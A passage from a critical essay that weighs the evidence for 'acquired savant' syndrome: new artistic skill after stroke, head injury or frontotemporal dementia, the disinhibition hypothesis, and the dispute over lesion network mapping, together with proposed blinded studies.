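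One woman began to feel sounds on her body about 18 months after a small stroke in the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex. The sensations were simple, such as pressure or tingling. *Neurophenomenology of induced and natural synaesthesia* reports that 91% of the sounds repeated in tests over three years produced consistent sensations. The researchers concluded that connections between the brain areas for hearing and touch had strengthened after the stroke.

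If they are right, damage led this woman's brain to develop something new, which counts against premise 4. It also doesn't support premise 5, because the link between sound and touch was new or newly strong, rather than a finished ability that already existed. Brogaard suggests that dying cells release large amounts of serotonin and glutamate, which makes nearby regions more excitable and may connect them in unusual ways. She cites the rapid onset of most reported cases as support. An onset after 18 months fits less well, because the extra activity around a small lesion in cats died down within about a month, although slower rewiring could have continued after that.

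Synaesthesia, however, is an experience rather than a skill. Seeing a figure whenever he looks at a formula could give Padgett something interesting to draw and a strong reason to keep drawing, but he would still have to learn to draw it accurately.

### Strokes followed by an urge to paint

The French woman's stroke damaged the left posterior insula and a neighbouring region, areas involved in touch and pain. Thomas-Anterion and colleagues report that she discovered new capabilities for painting, with an "episodic and compulsive need to paint", and that her emotions changed. She also had lasting nerve pain that grew worse when she painted in cold colours. Doctors can document her need to paint and her pain in a clinic, but these do not show whether she painted well, or whether she could have done so at 35. IASP's blog post *It hurts to be blue* nevertheless uses her case alone to suggest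 premise 6, that "every Joe and Joanne" might one day have an artistic streak revealed by stimulation.

An Israeli case comes closer to the reversal test described earlier. Pacific Standard's *A Blood Clot in the Brain, and an Artist Is Born* is about a 46-year-old accountant with no artistic training who began drawing in notebooks in hospital soon after a brain haemorrhage, then painted several pictures a day at home. He said he felt "suddenly able to see visual objects in a different perspective". Over the next eight months, the haemorrhage receded, his language gradually returned and his urge to make art diminished.

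An unrelated hobby would be unlikely to start with a haemorrhage and fade with it, so the damage probably did cause the change. The accountant's remark about seeing differently is also what Snyder would predict. But he may have lost only the urge to draw. To test whether he had also lost any skill, researchers could ask him for a drawing at eight months and have judges compare it with the hospital notebooks without knowing which was which.

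### Two clinical reports from Florida

Clinicians have also reported new talents after head injury in patients with no public profile. *Superlative Artistic Abilities in a Patient With Post-traumatic Brain Injury* (Kunadia, Aughtman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 40-year-old man who survived a severe all-terrain vehicle accident. Scans showed dead tissue in the undersides of both frontal lobes and in the left anterior temporal lobe, the region that matters most to the latent-capacity hypothesis. A few months later he began to paint, and over three years he also took up singing, composing, poetry, rap, philosophy and cooking, and started a radio talk show.

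The location of the damage makes this a valuable case, but the evidence of skill is weak. The patient himself reported that he had never practised art. His physician judged eight new pictures to be "remarkably outstanding", and the patient and his wife vouched for the cooking. The examination had found that he had lost his sense of smell and that his sense of taste was distorted, which would make it hard for him to cook superbly or judge the results. His range of activities is also odd, because a savant skill is narrow and this man had become more interested in almost everything, including religion. He also met the criteria for Geschwind syndrome, whose features include compulsive writing, philosophical preoccupations and a sense of personal destiny. Someone in that state might well produce a great deal of art and think highly of it. His pictures continued to improve over the three years,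 as a beginner's would.

Michael Hoffmann, who co-wrote that report, also led the 2026 clinic series in which nine of 73 patients were supposedly enhanced. The 73 were consecutive referrals between April 2021 and March 2024. Their average age was 55, 88% were men, and many were combat veterans. About four in five had depression, and nearly two-thirds had post-traumatic stress disorder. Many had injured their heads years or even decades before the clinic saw them. The 2021 patient could be among the nine, so adding the two reports together could count him twice.

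Hoffmann and colleagues used questionnaires and interviews to look for behavioural syndromes, and gave brief tests of thinking and naming. Every patient also had a brain scan. None of the listed tests measures skill in drawing, music or languages. The new abilities appeared months to decades after the injury, so some patients may have had time to learn them. One patient had reportedly become fluent in five languages, which an ordinary language exam could have checked. Hoffmann and colleagues say they had clear documentation of some abilities, such as artworks and published books, and they print one patient's portrait of Mark Twain, but they accepted other abilities on the patient's word.

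Hoffmann and colleagues accepted some abilities on a patient's word, including clairvoyance. They call the event the patient described "plausible" but concede that it must remain conjectural, and in their abstract they list precognition among the abilities they attribute to an overactive right hemisphere. There is no good evidence that anyone can foresee the future. A procedure that accepts such a claim will not detect patients who overstate how well they draw or understate how well they drew before. The series also had no comparison group, and the researchers report finding "no obvious savant syndromes" in it. The series is better evidence that patients report new talents after head injuries than that they have them.

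### Who judges the work

Pamela Heaton, a psychologist at Goldsmiths in London, told Fitzgerald that she was not convinced the syndrome exists. She had once watched a conference presentation on an acquired savant in which no art expert had evaluated the art. If brain damage makes someone obsessive and they happen to fixate on drawing, she asked, "is that savantism?" Her objection concerns premise 1 and applies to most of the cases here. Clemons has had his work exhibited and sold, which is a rough assessment of it, though buyers know his story when they decide what to pay. The accident survivor in Florida was assessed by his own doctor.

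The usual reply is that such cases are too rare to study any other way. Hoffmann and colleagues defend case series as an inexpensive way to find hypotheses worth testing, and they present their own findings as exploratory. This is partly reasonable, since nobody could run a trial that gave people strokes, and a single convincing case would prove that a finished skill can appear after damage. But rarity does not justify leaving the patients' work unjudged, because a doctor with only one such patient can still ask a few art teachers to make the blind comparison that would test premise 1.

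Closer examination seems to reduce the number of cases. Brogaard has evaluated about ten people with stories like Amato's and thinks five of them fit the syndrome. She puts the worldwide total of confirmed cases below 50, far fewer than Treffert recorded. Bernard Bendok, a neurosurgeon interested in music and the brain, told Fitzgerald that none of his brain-injured patients had suddenly become a virtuoso.

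### How many cases chance would produce

Adults often take up painting or music without having had a head injury. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in 2,000 takes up an art intensely in any given year. Among a million adults with head injuries, about 500 would then do so by chance within a year of the injury, and about ten within the first week. Those ten would have striking stories, and they would probably believe that the injury had caused their new interest.

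Hoffmann and colleagues cite an estimate of 55.9 million mild head injuries worldwide each year. If half of these happen to adults (another illustrative guess), chance would produce about 14,000 new enthusiasts a year. Even if the true rate were one adult in 200,000, it would produce about 140 a year. Treffert took more than thirty years to collect 91 acquired cases of every kind. Most new enthusiasts are not very good, and many have had some earlier interest. But the ones who reach a registry or a magazine are selected for being good and for saying they had no earlier interest.

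The same arithmetic counts against an argument by Brogaard, who told Live Science that Padgett probably tapped into something dormant in everyone, because it would be "quite a coincidence" for a man with a special brain to have an injury as well. If one adult in 100,000 had such a brain, and 28 million adults injured their heads each year, about 280 people a year would have both. The coincidence would be remarkable only if someone had picked Padgett out before the attack.

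We can learn almost nothing from the number of known cases until someone measures how often people take up an art without an injury, but this does not show that the cases are coincidences. Chance is a poor explanation for the accountant, whose urge faded as he recovered, for the woman who felt sounds, and for patients who become obsessive in several ways at once. In these cases the injury may well have been the cause, but it could have caused the obsession without releasing a skill.

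### A study that could settle it

A hospital could follow everyone it treats for a head injury, along with a comparison group of people of similar age who had broken a leg, since they also go through a shock, time off work and long empty days at home. At the outset, before anyone had a new talent and a reason to play down earlier practice, researchers would ask both groups about any instruments they had played, art classes they had taken and sketchbooks they had kept. They would then check the answers with relatives.

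Such a study would have to be large. If one adult in 2,000 in the comparison group took up an art intensely within a year, researchers would need roughly 47,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual threshold of statistical significance. Detecting a tenfold increase would take only about 2,000 in each group. An increase would show that head injuries make people take up art, but not whether they had become better at it.

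The best candidates for testing premise 2 are people whose brain damage doctors can predict, such as patients awaiting temporal lobe surgery for epilepsy or a tumour. Before the operation, each patient would make several serious attempts at drawing a bicycle from life, picking out a tune on a keyboard and naming the weekdays of ten dates. They would repeat the tasks with new material within days of recovering, then after a month and a year, and keep a diary of how long they practised. Patients having surgery elsewhere in the body would do the same, as a control for improvement through repetition. Judges would rate the drawings and recordings without knowing who made them or when.

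If a patient drew like a child before surgery and like a trained artist a week later, with almost no practice in between, the change would be very hard to explain as coincidence or the result of an obsession. If the drawings instead improved over the following year in step with the hours of practice recorded in a diary, the skill would have come from the practice, though the operation might have given the patient a reason to practise.

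## How damage to one brain region could free another

If premise 4 is right, and damage takes things away without adding skill, then a stroke patient who starts to paint well must have gained something by losing something. The usual explanation is disinhibition, which is possible because nerve cells can suppress one another as well as excite one another. It has four steps:

1. In the healthy brain, region A suppresses region B.
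2. Damage destroys A, or cuts its connection to B.
3. B becomes more active than it was.
4. Behaviour that depends on B changes.

Each step needs its own evidence. A scan taken after a stroke can establish step 2. Step 3 requires measurements of B's activity before and after the damage, and none of the six well-known cases of sudden damage has both. Step 4 is weaker than it looks because a change in behaviour is not necessarily an improvement.

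The grasp reflex is a simple example of disinhibition. A newborn closes its fingers around anything that touches its palm. The reflex fades in the first months of life, as the frontal lobes mature, and can return in adults with frontal lobe damage. The circuit must have survived under suppression for decades, so damage can release a behavior that a person has not shown since infancy. But the reflex is innate, so its return does not show that damage can release a skill people have to learn, such as landscape painting.

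Several other changes after brain damage can look like disinhibition. Social disinhibition, such as tactlessness, can occur without extra activity in any region that matters for art. A patient who no longer minds what people think may start showing pictures to strangers, which would make a private hobby look like a new talent. In regrowth, surviving cells form new connections, as probably happened in the woman who began to feel sounds 18 months after her stroke. In compensation, a person does a familiar task in a new way. Someone who has lost most of their words may draw to communicate, and will get better at drawing with daily practice.

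Timing helps to distinguish release from suppression, growth of new connections, and learning. Suppression ends when the suppressing cells stop firing, so behaviour can change within minutes or hours. New connections usually take days to months to form, and learning takes as long as the practice it requires. The distinction matters because new connections and learning both add something new to the brain, which premise 4 rules out.

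### Sight restored by a second injury

The strongest demonstration of disinhibition comes from cats. James Sprague, an anatomist at the University of Pennsylvania, reported in 1966 that cats ignored everything in one half of the visual field after he removed the visual cortex on the opposite side of the brain. He then removed the superior colliculus on the side where the cortex was still intact. The superior colliculi are two small bumps in the midbrain that help turn the eyes and head towards things. After this second injury, the cats began turning towards objects in the blind half of the field again.

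The cats still had a colliculus on the side of the missing cortex, but it had lost the cortex's support and was still being suppressed by the other side of the midbrain. The second injury removed the suppression, as did cutting the bridge of fibres between the two colliculi. Sprague and his colleagues later traced much of the suppression to fibres that come from a different region, the substantia nigra, and cross in that bridge. So even when experimenters could choose which tissue to cut, the obvious source of the suppression, the opposite colliculus, was at least partly the wrong one.

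Stephen Lomber and Bertram Payne published a reversible version in 1996. They cooled a patch of cortex on one side of a cat's brain, which stops its cells from firing, and the cat ignored objects on the opposite side. When they also cooled the matching patch in the other hemisphere, the cat responded to those objects again. Because the effect of cooling wears off, they could switch the ability off and on in the same animal, too quickly for regrowth or learning to explain the change. In cats, the effect therefore passes the reversal test that premise 5 requires.

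Something similar happens in people with spatial neglect, who ignore things on their left, usually after a stroke in the right hemisphere. In the 1970s the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne proposed that each hemisphere directs attention towards the opposite side of space and restrains the other hemisphere from doing the same. On this view, a stroke on the right weakens the pull to the left and also leaves the left hemisphere's pull to the right unopposed. In 1996 Patrik Vuilleumier and colleagues described a patient whose severe neglect after a stroke in the right parietal lobe disappeared abruptly after a second stroke, in the left frontal lobe. Rivalry between the hemispheres is the natural explanation, though scans of other patients with neglect have not always found the overactive left hemisphere that the theory predicts.

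Healthy people can also gain from such an imbalance. In 2001, Claus Hilgetag, Hugo Théoret and Alvaro Pascual-Leone reported that after low-frequency rTMS over one parietal lobe, volunteers became better at detecting small visual targets on the same side as the stimulation and worse at detecting them on the opposite side. Their attention had shifted toward the stimulated side, so a test with targets only on that side would have shown just the improvement.

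Kapur's 1996 review of paradoxical functional facilitation, published in *Brain*, collected findings of this kind in animals and people. He distinguished damage that restores a function to normal from damage that raises performance above normal. The first kind is better established, and the Sprague effect is its classic example. The second is closer to what an acquired savant would need, but a score above normal need not mean that the damage freed a superior ability. People with amnesia, for instance, are less likely than healthy people to "remember" a word that fits the theme of a list but was never on it, because they retain less of the theme.

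None of these cases involves a new skill. The cats could turn towards objects before their first operation, the stroke patient had presumably noticed things on his left all his life, and the volunteers could already detect the targets. Within that limit, the experiments support premise 4, because the function already existed and the gain came from removing something. To apply the same reasoning to a new painter, researchers would have to show that the painter's gain also came from lifting suppression, which requires identifying the suppressor.

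### Mapping a lesion onto healthy brains

The main method for finding suppressors in patients is lesion network mapping. Researchers introduced it in 2015 to explain why damage in quite different places can cause the same symptom. They assume that these places belong to one network. Joutsa, Corp and Fox reported in a 2022 review that researchers had applied the method to more than 40 symptoms or groups of symptoms.

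Hospital scans usually show where a lesion is, but not how that tissue communicated with the rest of the brain before the damage. So researchers use connectivity data from healthy people, typically 1,000 volunteers scanned at rest. Two regions have positive functional connectivity if their activity tends to rise and fall together, and negative connectivity if one tends to rise while the other falls. Researchers record these relationships in a table, or matrix, with a row and a column for every region.

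A lesion selects the row for the place it damaged. If it covers several regions, researchers average their rows. They repeat this for every patient and combine the results, and the average is the map:

map value at region r = (sum, over all patients, of the connectivity between the patient's lesion and r) ÷ (number of patients)

The table below is an invented example. It lists six possible lesion sites and four other regions, W to Z, whose connections with those sites are known.

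| Lesion site | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

If three patients with the same symptom have lesions at sites 1, 2 and 3, their map is the average of the first three rows: 0.5 for W, 0.2 for X, 0.0 for Y and −0.3 for Z. A researcher might conclude that the symptom arises from a network centred on W, and that Z works against that network.

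Researchers often apply a threshold, keeping only the connections that differ clearly from zero across the 1,000 volunteers, and then count how many lesions share each connection. Even a small average connection can pass this threshold, because with 1,000 people a *t* value of 5 requires the average to be only about 0.16 standard deviations from zero.

### A proposed circuit for creativity

Kutsche, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease*, used a version of this method to look for a brain circuit behind creativity. They started with healthy people instead of patients, collecting 36 brain imaging studies in which 857 participants (average age 24) did creative tasks such as music, drawing, writing or thinking up unusual ideas. The studies reported 415 points in the brain that were more active during these tasks than during a control task.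 The points were widely scattered, so the researchers treated each study's points as if they were a lesion and looked up their connections in scans of 1,000 healthy people.

In 86% of the studies, the points belonged to one circuit, defined by negative connectivity to the right frontal pole, the region at the front of the right hemisphere. Negative connectivity here means that when activity in a resting brain rises in the regions that creative tasks activate, it tends to fall in the right frontal pole. The result held when the researchers compared the 36 maps with maps from random points in the grey matter and with 150 maps from studies of working memory. Points from 30 further creativity studies also fell within the circuit more often than expected by chance.

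Kutsche and colleagues then checked the circuit against data from an earlier experiment, in which 56 patients with lesions in five different areas did creativity tasks. The patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobe did worst, and their lesions overlapped with the regions that creative tasks activate. The patients with damage to the frontal pole were the least impaired. They outscored healthy people on one task, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a group that takes several tasks is more likely to score higher on one of them by chance.

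For dementia, the researchers used published maps of where tissue shrinks in seven diseases. In the semantic variant of FTD, which doctors have linked to new artistic activity, 75% of the shrunken points had positive connectivity to the right frontal pole. In the nonfluent variant, 68% had negative connectivity to it. The contrast fits the theory, but the evidence that creativity declines in the nonfluent variant comes from a single case report. The researchers also found that damage in newly creative FTD patients had negative connectivity to the creativity points (p = 0.04), while damage in other FTD patients had no clear connectivity to them in either direction. Because each group was compared separately with zero, these results do not establish that the groups differ.

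The researchers speculate that the right frontal pole actively suppresses creativity, so damage to it or its allied areas releases creativity. They call this paradoxical functional facilitation. If they are right, this region could be the suppressor that the latent-capacity hypothesis needs, whereas Snyder emphasises the left anterior temporal lobe.

### The dispute over the method

Less than a year later, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argued that the method produces much the same map whatever the condition. Martijn van den Heuvel, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, had noticed the problem in December 2024 while trying the method on psychosis, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*. The published network looked oddly like the ones for addiction and depression.

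The invented table shows how this can happen. Suppose a second disease has lesions at sites 4, 5 and 6, none of which are damaged in the first. Its map is 0.5 for W, 0.1 for X, 0.1 for Y and −0.3 for Z, almost the same as the first disease's map. W has strong connections with most places, so it ranks near the top in almost any average. Across the 20 possible sets of three sites, W has the highest value in all 20 and Z has the lowest in 19.

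A region's degree is the sum of its connections in the full matrix. As the number of scattered lesions grows, the average of their rows approaches the average of all the rows, which is each region's degree divided by a constant. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that maps from just ten scattered lesions noticeably resemble degree, with correlations above 0.44. With 20 to 25 lesions, a typical number for these studies, the correlation exceeds 0.62. They also replaced the standard software, which takes 10 to 12 hours for 50 lesions, with a method that only selects and sums rows. It took less than ten seconds and gave nearly identical maps.

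They then re-analysed 102 published networks and found that 78 were significantly related to degree. The networks for addiction, migraine, stuttering and a disturbed sense of agency correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.89, although these conditions have little in common. When the researchers moved the lesions to random places, several networks hardly changed. In the maps for which they had the lesions, nine general properties of the matrix from healthy brains explained an average of 93% of the variation.

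Creativity was one of the conditions in the re-analysis. The frontal pole, insula and anterior cingulate cortex are among the regions that appear most often across all 102 networks. Van den Heuvel and colleagues argue that a frontal pole target proposed for treating addiction, also defined by negative connectivity, is probably a product of the method. Because the same procedure finds the frontal pole for addiction, it is doubtful that Kutsche and colleagues have identified a region that specifically suppresses artistic creativity.

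The dementia check has a related weakness. About 47% of the connections in the standard healthy matrix are negative, and the brain's regions fall into large groups that tend to be active at different times. If two diseases mostly damage regions in opposing groups, the damaged regions' connections to the frontal pole will have opposite signs. The semantic and nonfluent variants could differ in this way even if the frontal pole had nothing to do with creativity.

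### The replies and the null models

The method's defenders say the critics have refuted only a crude version of it. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports the response of two defenders. Shan Siddiqi is a Harvard psychiatrist who has co-written more than 30 papers using the method, and Michael Fox helped to invent it and is an author of the creativity study. They re-analysed their own data with specialists in imaging statistics and concluded that the maps do differ by disease. According to Siddiqi, careful users already remove the shared pattern with specificity tests, which compare the lesions for one condition with lesions for others, and van den Heuvel's team did not use them. Fox conceded that he and his colleagues had never published a clear "cookbook" for the analysis.

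Van den Heuvel and colleagues examined specificity tests using simulated lesions that caused no symptoms. When the lesions in a set overlapped even slightly, 10% of sets passed both of the usual tests, and with a little more overlap, 64% passed. Passing therefore shows that the lesions are not spread evenly over the brain, but not that they share a network responsible for a symptom. Points from creativity experiments are not spread evenly, since they all come from people who were awake and doing a task, so the comparison with working memory is much more informative than the comparison with random points. It is still only one comparison, and the right frontal pole might distinguish working memory from many kinds of task unrelated to art.

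A better approach is to compare the results with a null model, which shows what the method would produce if the lesions had nothing in common. In the invented table, the first disease's strongest result by far was W, with an average of 0.5. But 11 of the 20 possible sets of three sites give W an average at least that high. X scored 0.2, and seven of the 20 sets equal or exceed that. Neither result would be evidence that the lesions have something in common.

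In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a null model for real lesions, similar to one that Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash had proposed. They moved each lesion around the brain at random 10,000 times, preserving its size and shape and how much the lesions overlapped, and kept only the regions where the real lesions produced stronger results than the displaced ones. The visual cortex remained for 40 patients with visual deficits, as expected. The hippocampus was among the regions that remained for amnesia, and the putamen remained for stuttering. No regions remained for migraine, a mixture of unrelated lesions or artificial lesions. *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* uses the same kind of test and reports a network for depression.

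These results answer the strongest form of the criticism, that the maps cannot contain anything specific. But van den Heuvel and colleagues had also tried a null model, and 70 of the 78 maps they could test failed to beat it. They doubt that any null model can fix the method, because random lesions keep producing the same few patterns. The two groups used different tests, so their counts are not directly comparable, but both found that some maps fail. The maps that pass may also add less than they appear to. Many of the lesions that cause visual deficits are presumably in or near the visual system, so it is not surprising that their strongest connections are with the visual cortex.

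Evidence on whether the maps are useful is mixed. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London whose view falls between the two camps, pointed Askham to a 2020 study in which lesion network mapping failed to predict stroke patients' impairments from their lesions. Aaron Boes, another of the method's inventors, told The Transmitter that his laboratory often finds that the method improves predictions.

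The creativity circuit is best treated as an untested suggestion. Cui and colleagues showed that a null model can work with points from imaging experiments as well as with lesions, by using one to recover the expected networks for language, movement and social thinking. Researchers could run the 415 creativity points through the same procedure, then compare them with points from a dozen other kinds of task. If the right frontal pole still stood out in both tests, the case for a creativity circuit would be much stronger.

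That would still not show that the frontal pole suppresses anything. Hirabayashi (2026) points out in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals* that the method relies on correlations, which cannot show which part of a network causes a symptom or whether a treatment should activate or inhibit it. Two regions can have negative connectivity because one suppresses the other, or because a third region drives them in opposite directions. Negative connectivity can also come from data processing, because many researchers subtract the brain's average signal from every region before calculating the correlations, which pushes some of them below zero. Testing step 1 of disinhibition requires an experiment like the ones on cats, in which researchers turn A off and observe B.

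Kutsche and colleagues cite one experiment of roughly this kind as evidence that magnetic inhibition of the right frontal pole can increase novelty seeking. But the experiment, which Wojciech Zajkowski, Malgorzata Kossut and Robert Wilson published in 2017, suggests the opposite. After the stimulation, volunteers were less inclined to choose an option to learn more about it.

### Why more activity is not yet skill

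Even if all four steps hold and damage to the frontal pole makes some patients' visual areas more active, those patients may not draw better. That depends on what the visual areas already contain and on what the rest of the brain can do with it.

Extra activity in a brain region is often useless by itself. An epileptic seizure in the motor cortex, an extreme case of heightened activity, makes a limb jerk. Some people who lose much of their sight see vivid patterns and faces, probably because their visual cortex is active without its usual input. Seeing such images does not teach anyone to draw them, and the same is true of Padgett's figures. Practicing a task often lowers activity in the regions that carry it out, so a brighter patch on a scan could mean that the person finds the task hard.

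A colliculus freed from suppression can turn a cat's head because evolved connections already link it to the muscles that move the head. No comparable connections link seeing a street to drawing it, so disinhibition could explain a sudden drawing skill only if the person had already learned the necessary hand control, perhaps from years of handwriting or technical work. Disinhibition fits best with the less dramatic kinds of latent capacity, namely a hidden perceptual process or an ordinary ability the person had never used.

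Kutsche and colleagues also suggest that the frontal pole may help people evaluate their own ideas and censor the poor ones, rather than holding back a finished skill. Losing this censorship would increase output, which can be mistaken for talent. If one in 50 of a man's sketches is good, and he goes from ten sketches a year to 1,000, he will go from one good sketch every five years to 20 a year without drawing any better. The average quality of his sketches might even fall, because he no longer notices which ones to abandon.

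Kutsche and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet tested how magnetic stimulation of the right frontal pole affects creativity. A test based on drawing should measure the number of drawings separately from their quality. After both real and sham stimulation, volunteers would draw as much as they liked in one session and make a fixed number of drawings in another. Judges would rate the fixed set without knowing which stimulation the volunteers had received. If real stimulation only increased how much volunteers drew when there was no limit, it would have released an urge or removed a hesitation. Higher ratings for the fixed set after real stimulation would be better evidence that it had released an ability.

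## New artists with frontotemporal dementia, and how good their work is

Disinhibition is needed as an explanation only if patients really gain a skill, which is premise 1. People with FTD are the best group for checking this premise because specialist clinics see hundreds of them, examine them repeatedly as the disease advances, and sometimes keep their artwork.

Of Miller's early patients, the businessman has the best claim to real skill, but his awards from local art shows do not indicate how he compared with other amateurs who had painted for as long. Another of the five visual artists in Miller's 1998 report was a photographer. *Frontal lobe neurology and the creative mind* (2014), by de Souza, Guimarães and colleagues, describes how this patient compulsively took pictures in pursuit of a "perfect image". The same compulsiveness caused so much social trouble that the patient ended up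 in an institution.

Estimates of how common these patients are vary considerably. *Creative therapy in health and disease* gives one estimate of 17% of 69 people with FTD, or 12 people, evidently the 12 in Miller's 2000 report. But in de Souza and colleagues' table of published cases, only five of those 12 showed a new ability, three in visual art and two in music. Six, including two inventors and a bridge player, had only kept an ability they already had. The other was a sculptor with an earlier interest in art.

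### Anne Adams and *Boléro*

Anne Adams, a Canadian scientist, is probably the best-known artist with a disease in this family. She taught physics and chemistry, raised four children and returned to science at 35 as a cell biologist. Potter (2008), in *Much Madness is Divinest Sense*, reports that Adams left research at 46 to nurse her son after a car crash. He recovered faster than expected, but she did not return to research. Over the next few years she became absorbed in painting and eventually spent all her days in her studio.

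At 53 she started *Unravelling Boléro*, a visual version of Maurice Ravel's orchestral piece, in which two melodies repeat over 340 bars while the orchestra grows louder. She painted one figure for each bar, using height to show the volume, shape to show the quality of the notes and colour to show the pitch. At 58 she painted *Pi*, which includes a grid of 32 by 46 squares for the first 1,471 digits of pi and the decimal point, with a colour for each digit from 0 to 9. She had no trouble with language yet and did not know that she was ill. Ravel, who also developed a progressive loss of language, had written *Boléro* at 53 too.

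Adams's skill is hard to dispute. *Boléro* and *Pi* depend more on an ingenious rule and great patience than on drawing ability, but *Unravelling Boléro* (Seeley, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) reports that her later paintings moved towards photographic realism when she could barely speak. Premise 1 probably holds for her, but premises 2 and 3 are much weaker, because she had made architectural drawings and watercolours when she was younger, and seven years passed between her leaving science and starting *Boléro*.

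Seeley and colleagues found severe shrinkage on the left side of Adams's brain, including frontal areas needed for speech. They also found more grey matter and blood flow than normal at the back of the right hemisphere, in areas that combine information from several senses. In *A Disease That Allowed Torrents of Creativity*, Miller explains that the frontal cortex usually inhibits these posterior areas and that creativity emerges when that inhibition is lifted. But Adams took up painting about ten years before her diagnosis, according to NEJM Clinician, and a decade of daily painting could have enlarged the same areas.

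Adams's illness also fits badly with the creativity circuit that Kutsche and colleagues proposed. They assumed that creativity declines in the nonfluent variant of FTD, the kind of language loss she had.

### Seventeen patients out of 689

*Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia* (Friedberg, Pasquini and colleagues, 2023) used the records of Miller's clinic in San Francisco to estimate how often dementia produces an artist. Between 2002 and 2019, the clinic assessed 734 people with FTD or a closely related disorder, 689 of whom had usable records. One neurologist checked these records for new skills in visual art, a substantial increase in the amount of art, or a change of style. A change of style alone counted only if the patient's loss of knowledge about objects could not explain it. Two colleagues then reviewed 68 patients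 without knowing the neurologist's verdicts, and the three largely agreed (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Seventeen patients, or 2.5%, met at least one criterion. Eight of them had no earlier interest in art, seven had some, and two were already artists and changed their style. So only about 1.2% of all the patients match the popular picture of someone who never cared about art and then starts to paint. The rate was higher in the semantic variant, with eight artists among 120 patients (6.7%), though these are not necessarily the same eight who had no earlier interest.

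The true rate could be higher or lower. Some families probably never mentioned a new hobby, and some doctors who heard about one probably didn't write it down. But a clinic famous for its artists is likely to attract more of them. At the earlier illustrative rate of one adult in 2,000 a year, about two people in a group of 689 would happen to take up an art intensely over any five-year period. Chance could account for some of the 17, but probably not most, and it would not explain why the semantic variant has so many.

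For most of the 17, the change came at or shortly after the first symptoms of dementia. For four, it came before any symptoms. The disease could still have caused it, because brain tissue can shrink for years before anyone notices a symptom.

Friedberg and colleagues obtained work by 11 of the 17, including paintings, quilts, jewellery, sculpture and pottery. They described the work but did not have anyone rate its quality. Bright colours were common. Human faces were rare, and those that appeared often had bizarre expressions that conveyed no natural emotion. Two patients with the semantic variant sculpted animals that lacked the features of any particular species. This description is hard to reconcile with the claim by Calderone, De Luca and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty in the shadow of neurodegenerative disease*, that some people with FTD "create labors of uncommon emotional intensity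 and depth".

Friedberg and colleagues matched each artist with three other patients who had the same diagnosis and were at a similar stage but had shown no change in their art. In the study's one drawing test, patients copied a complicated figure. The artists scored 15.3 out of 17 on average and the other patients 14.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Copying a figure is a crude test of drawing skill, and both groups scored near the maximum, so the test could have missed a real difference.

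The artists were clearly better at drawing the figure from memory ten minutes later (9.9 against 6.4). They also remembered more words and did better on a general test of cognition (27.1 out of 30 against 22.7). The simplest explanation is that they were less impaired overall, and that people with FTD tend to take up art only while they are still well enough to do it.

### What the scans showed

The artists and the matched patients had lost brain tissue in the same places. Friedberg and colleagues then applied a form of the disputed network mapping method to scans of 175 healthy people. They looked for regions with negative connectivity to the most shrunken 1% of each patient's brain.

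For all 17 artists, the method identified a region at the back of the brain, near the midline, that contributes to visual imagery and to guiding the hand. Friedberg and colleagues suggest that the shrunken areas normally suppress this region and that the disease removes that suppression. But the method also identified the region for 45 of the 51 patients who had not become artists. If the six exceptions were distributed at random among the 68 patients, the chance that none of them was an artist would be about one in six. A direct comparison of the two groups' maps found no significant difference either, nor did one limited to the semantic variant.

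Even if the disease does release this region, the release poorly predicts who will paint. If the pattern is as common among the clinic's other patients as it was among the 51, about 610 of the 689 patients would have it. Of those 610, 17 (2.8%) became artists, which is only slightly more than the 2.5% for the whole clinic.

Friedberg and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. Because so few patients take up art, they suggest that the brain change leads to it only under certain conditions, such as "a latent visual artistic talent or a conducive environment". Premise 6 is false if patients need a talent that most people lack. It could still be true if they need a favourable setting, such as free time and a spouse who buys art supplies, but someone would then have to show that the same setting does not also turn healthy retired people into painters.

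Among the artists, those with more grey matter in the visual region also tended to have more in the part of the motor cortex that controls the right hand. This correlation was weaker in healthy people and absent in the other patients. Friedberg and colleagues offer two explanations. Months or years of making art may have built up both regions, or the artists may have had this trait all their lives and been predisposed to make art. Neither practice nor a personal gift would support the idea that everyone has a latent, fully formed skill. The finding is tentative because it depends on 17 people and the researchers did not correct for the many places in the brain where a correlation could have appeared by chance.

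The most interesting evidence comes from a woman with the semantic variant who happened to have two brain scans 14 months apart, one before and one after she began making pictures with coloured pencils. The scans measured glucose use in each part of the brain. It fell in her frontal and temporal lobes, as expected, but rose in the visual region from the average for comparable healthy people to 0.83 standard deviations above it.

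The well-known cases of sudden damage have no such before-and-after measurement, and disinhibition predicts the rise. But several months of drawing might have the same effect. Friedberg and colleagues also had no comparable pairs of scans from patients with the semantic variant who did not take up art, so the rise may be common in those patients too.

### Painting more, better or differently

The criteria for the 17 artists combine changes that can happen separately. Painting ten pictures a week instead of one is an increase in output, while gaining better control of line, colour and perspective is an increase in skill. A painter who switches from neat landscapes to wild ones has changed style, and the new pictures may be better or worse. Psychologists usually define creativity as producing something new and valuable. Premise 1 requires a gain in skill, but many of the reports document only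 one of the other changes.

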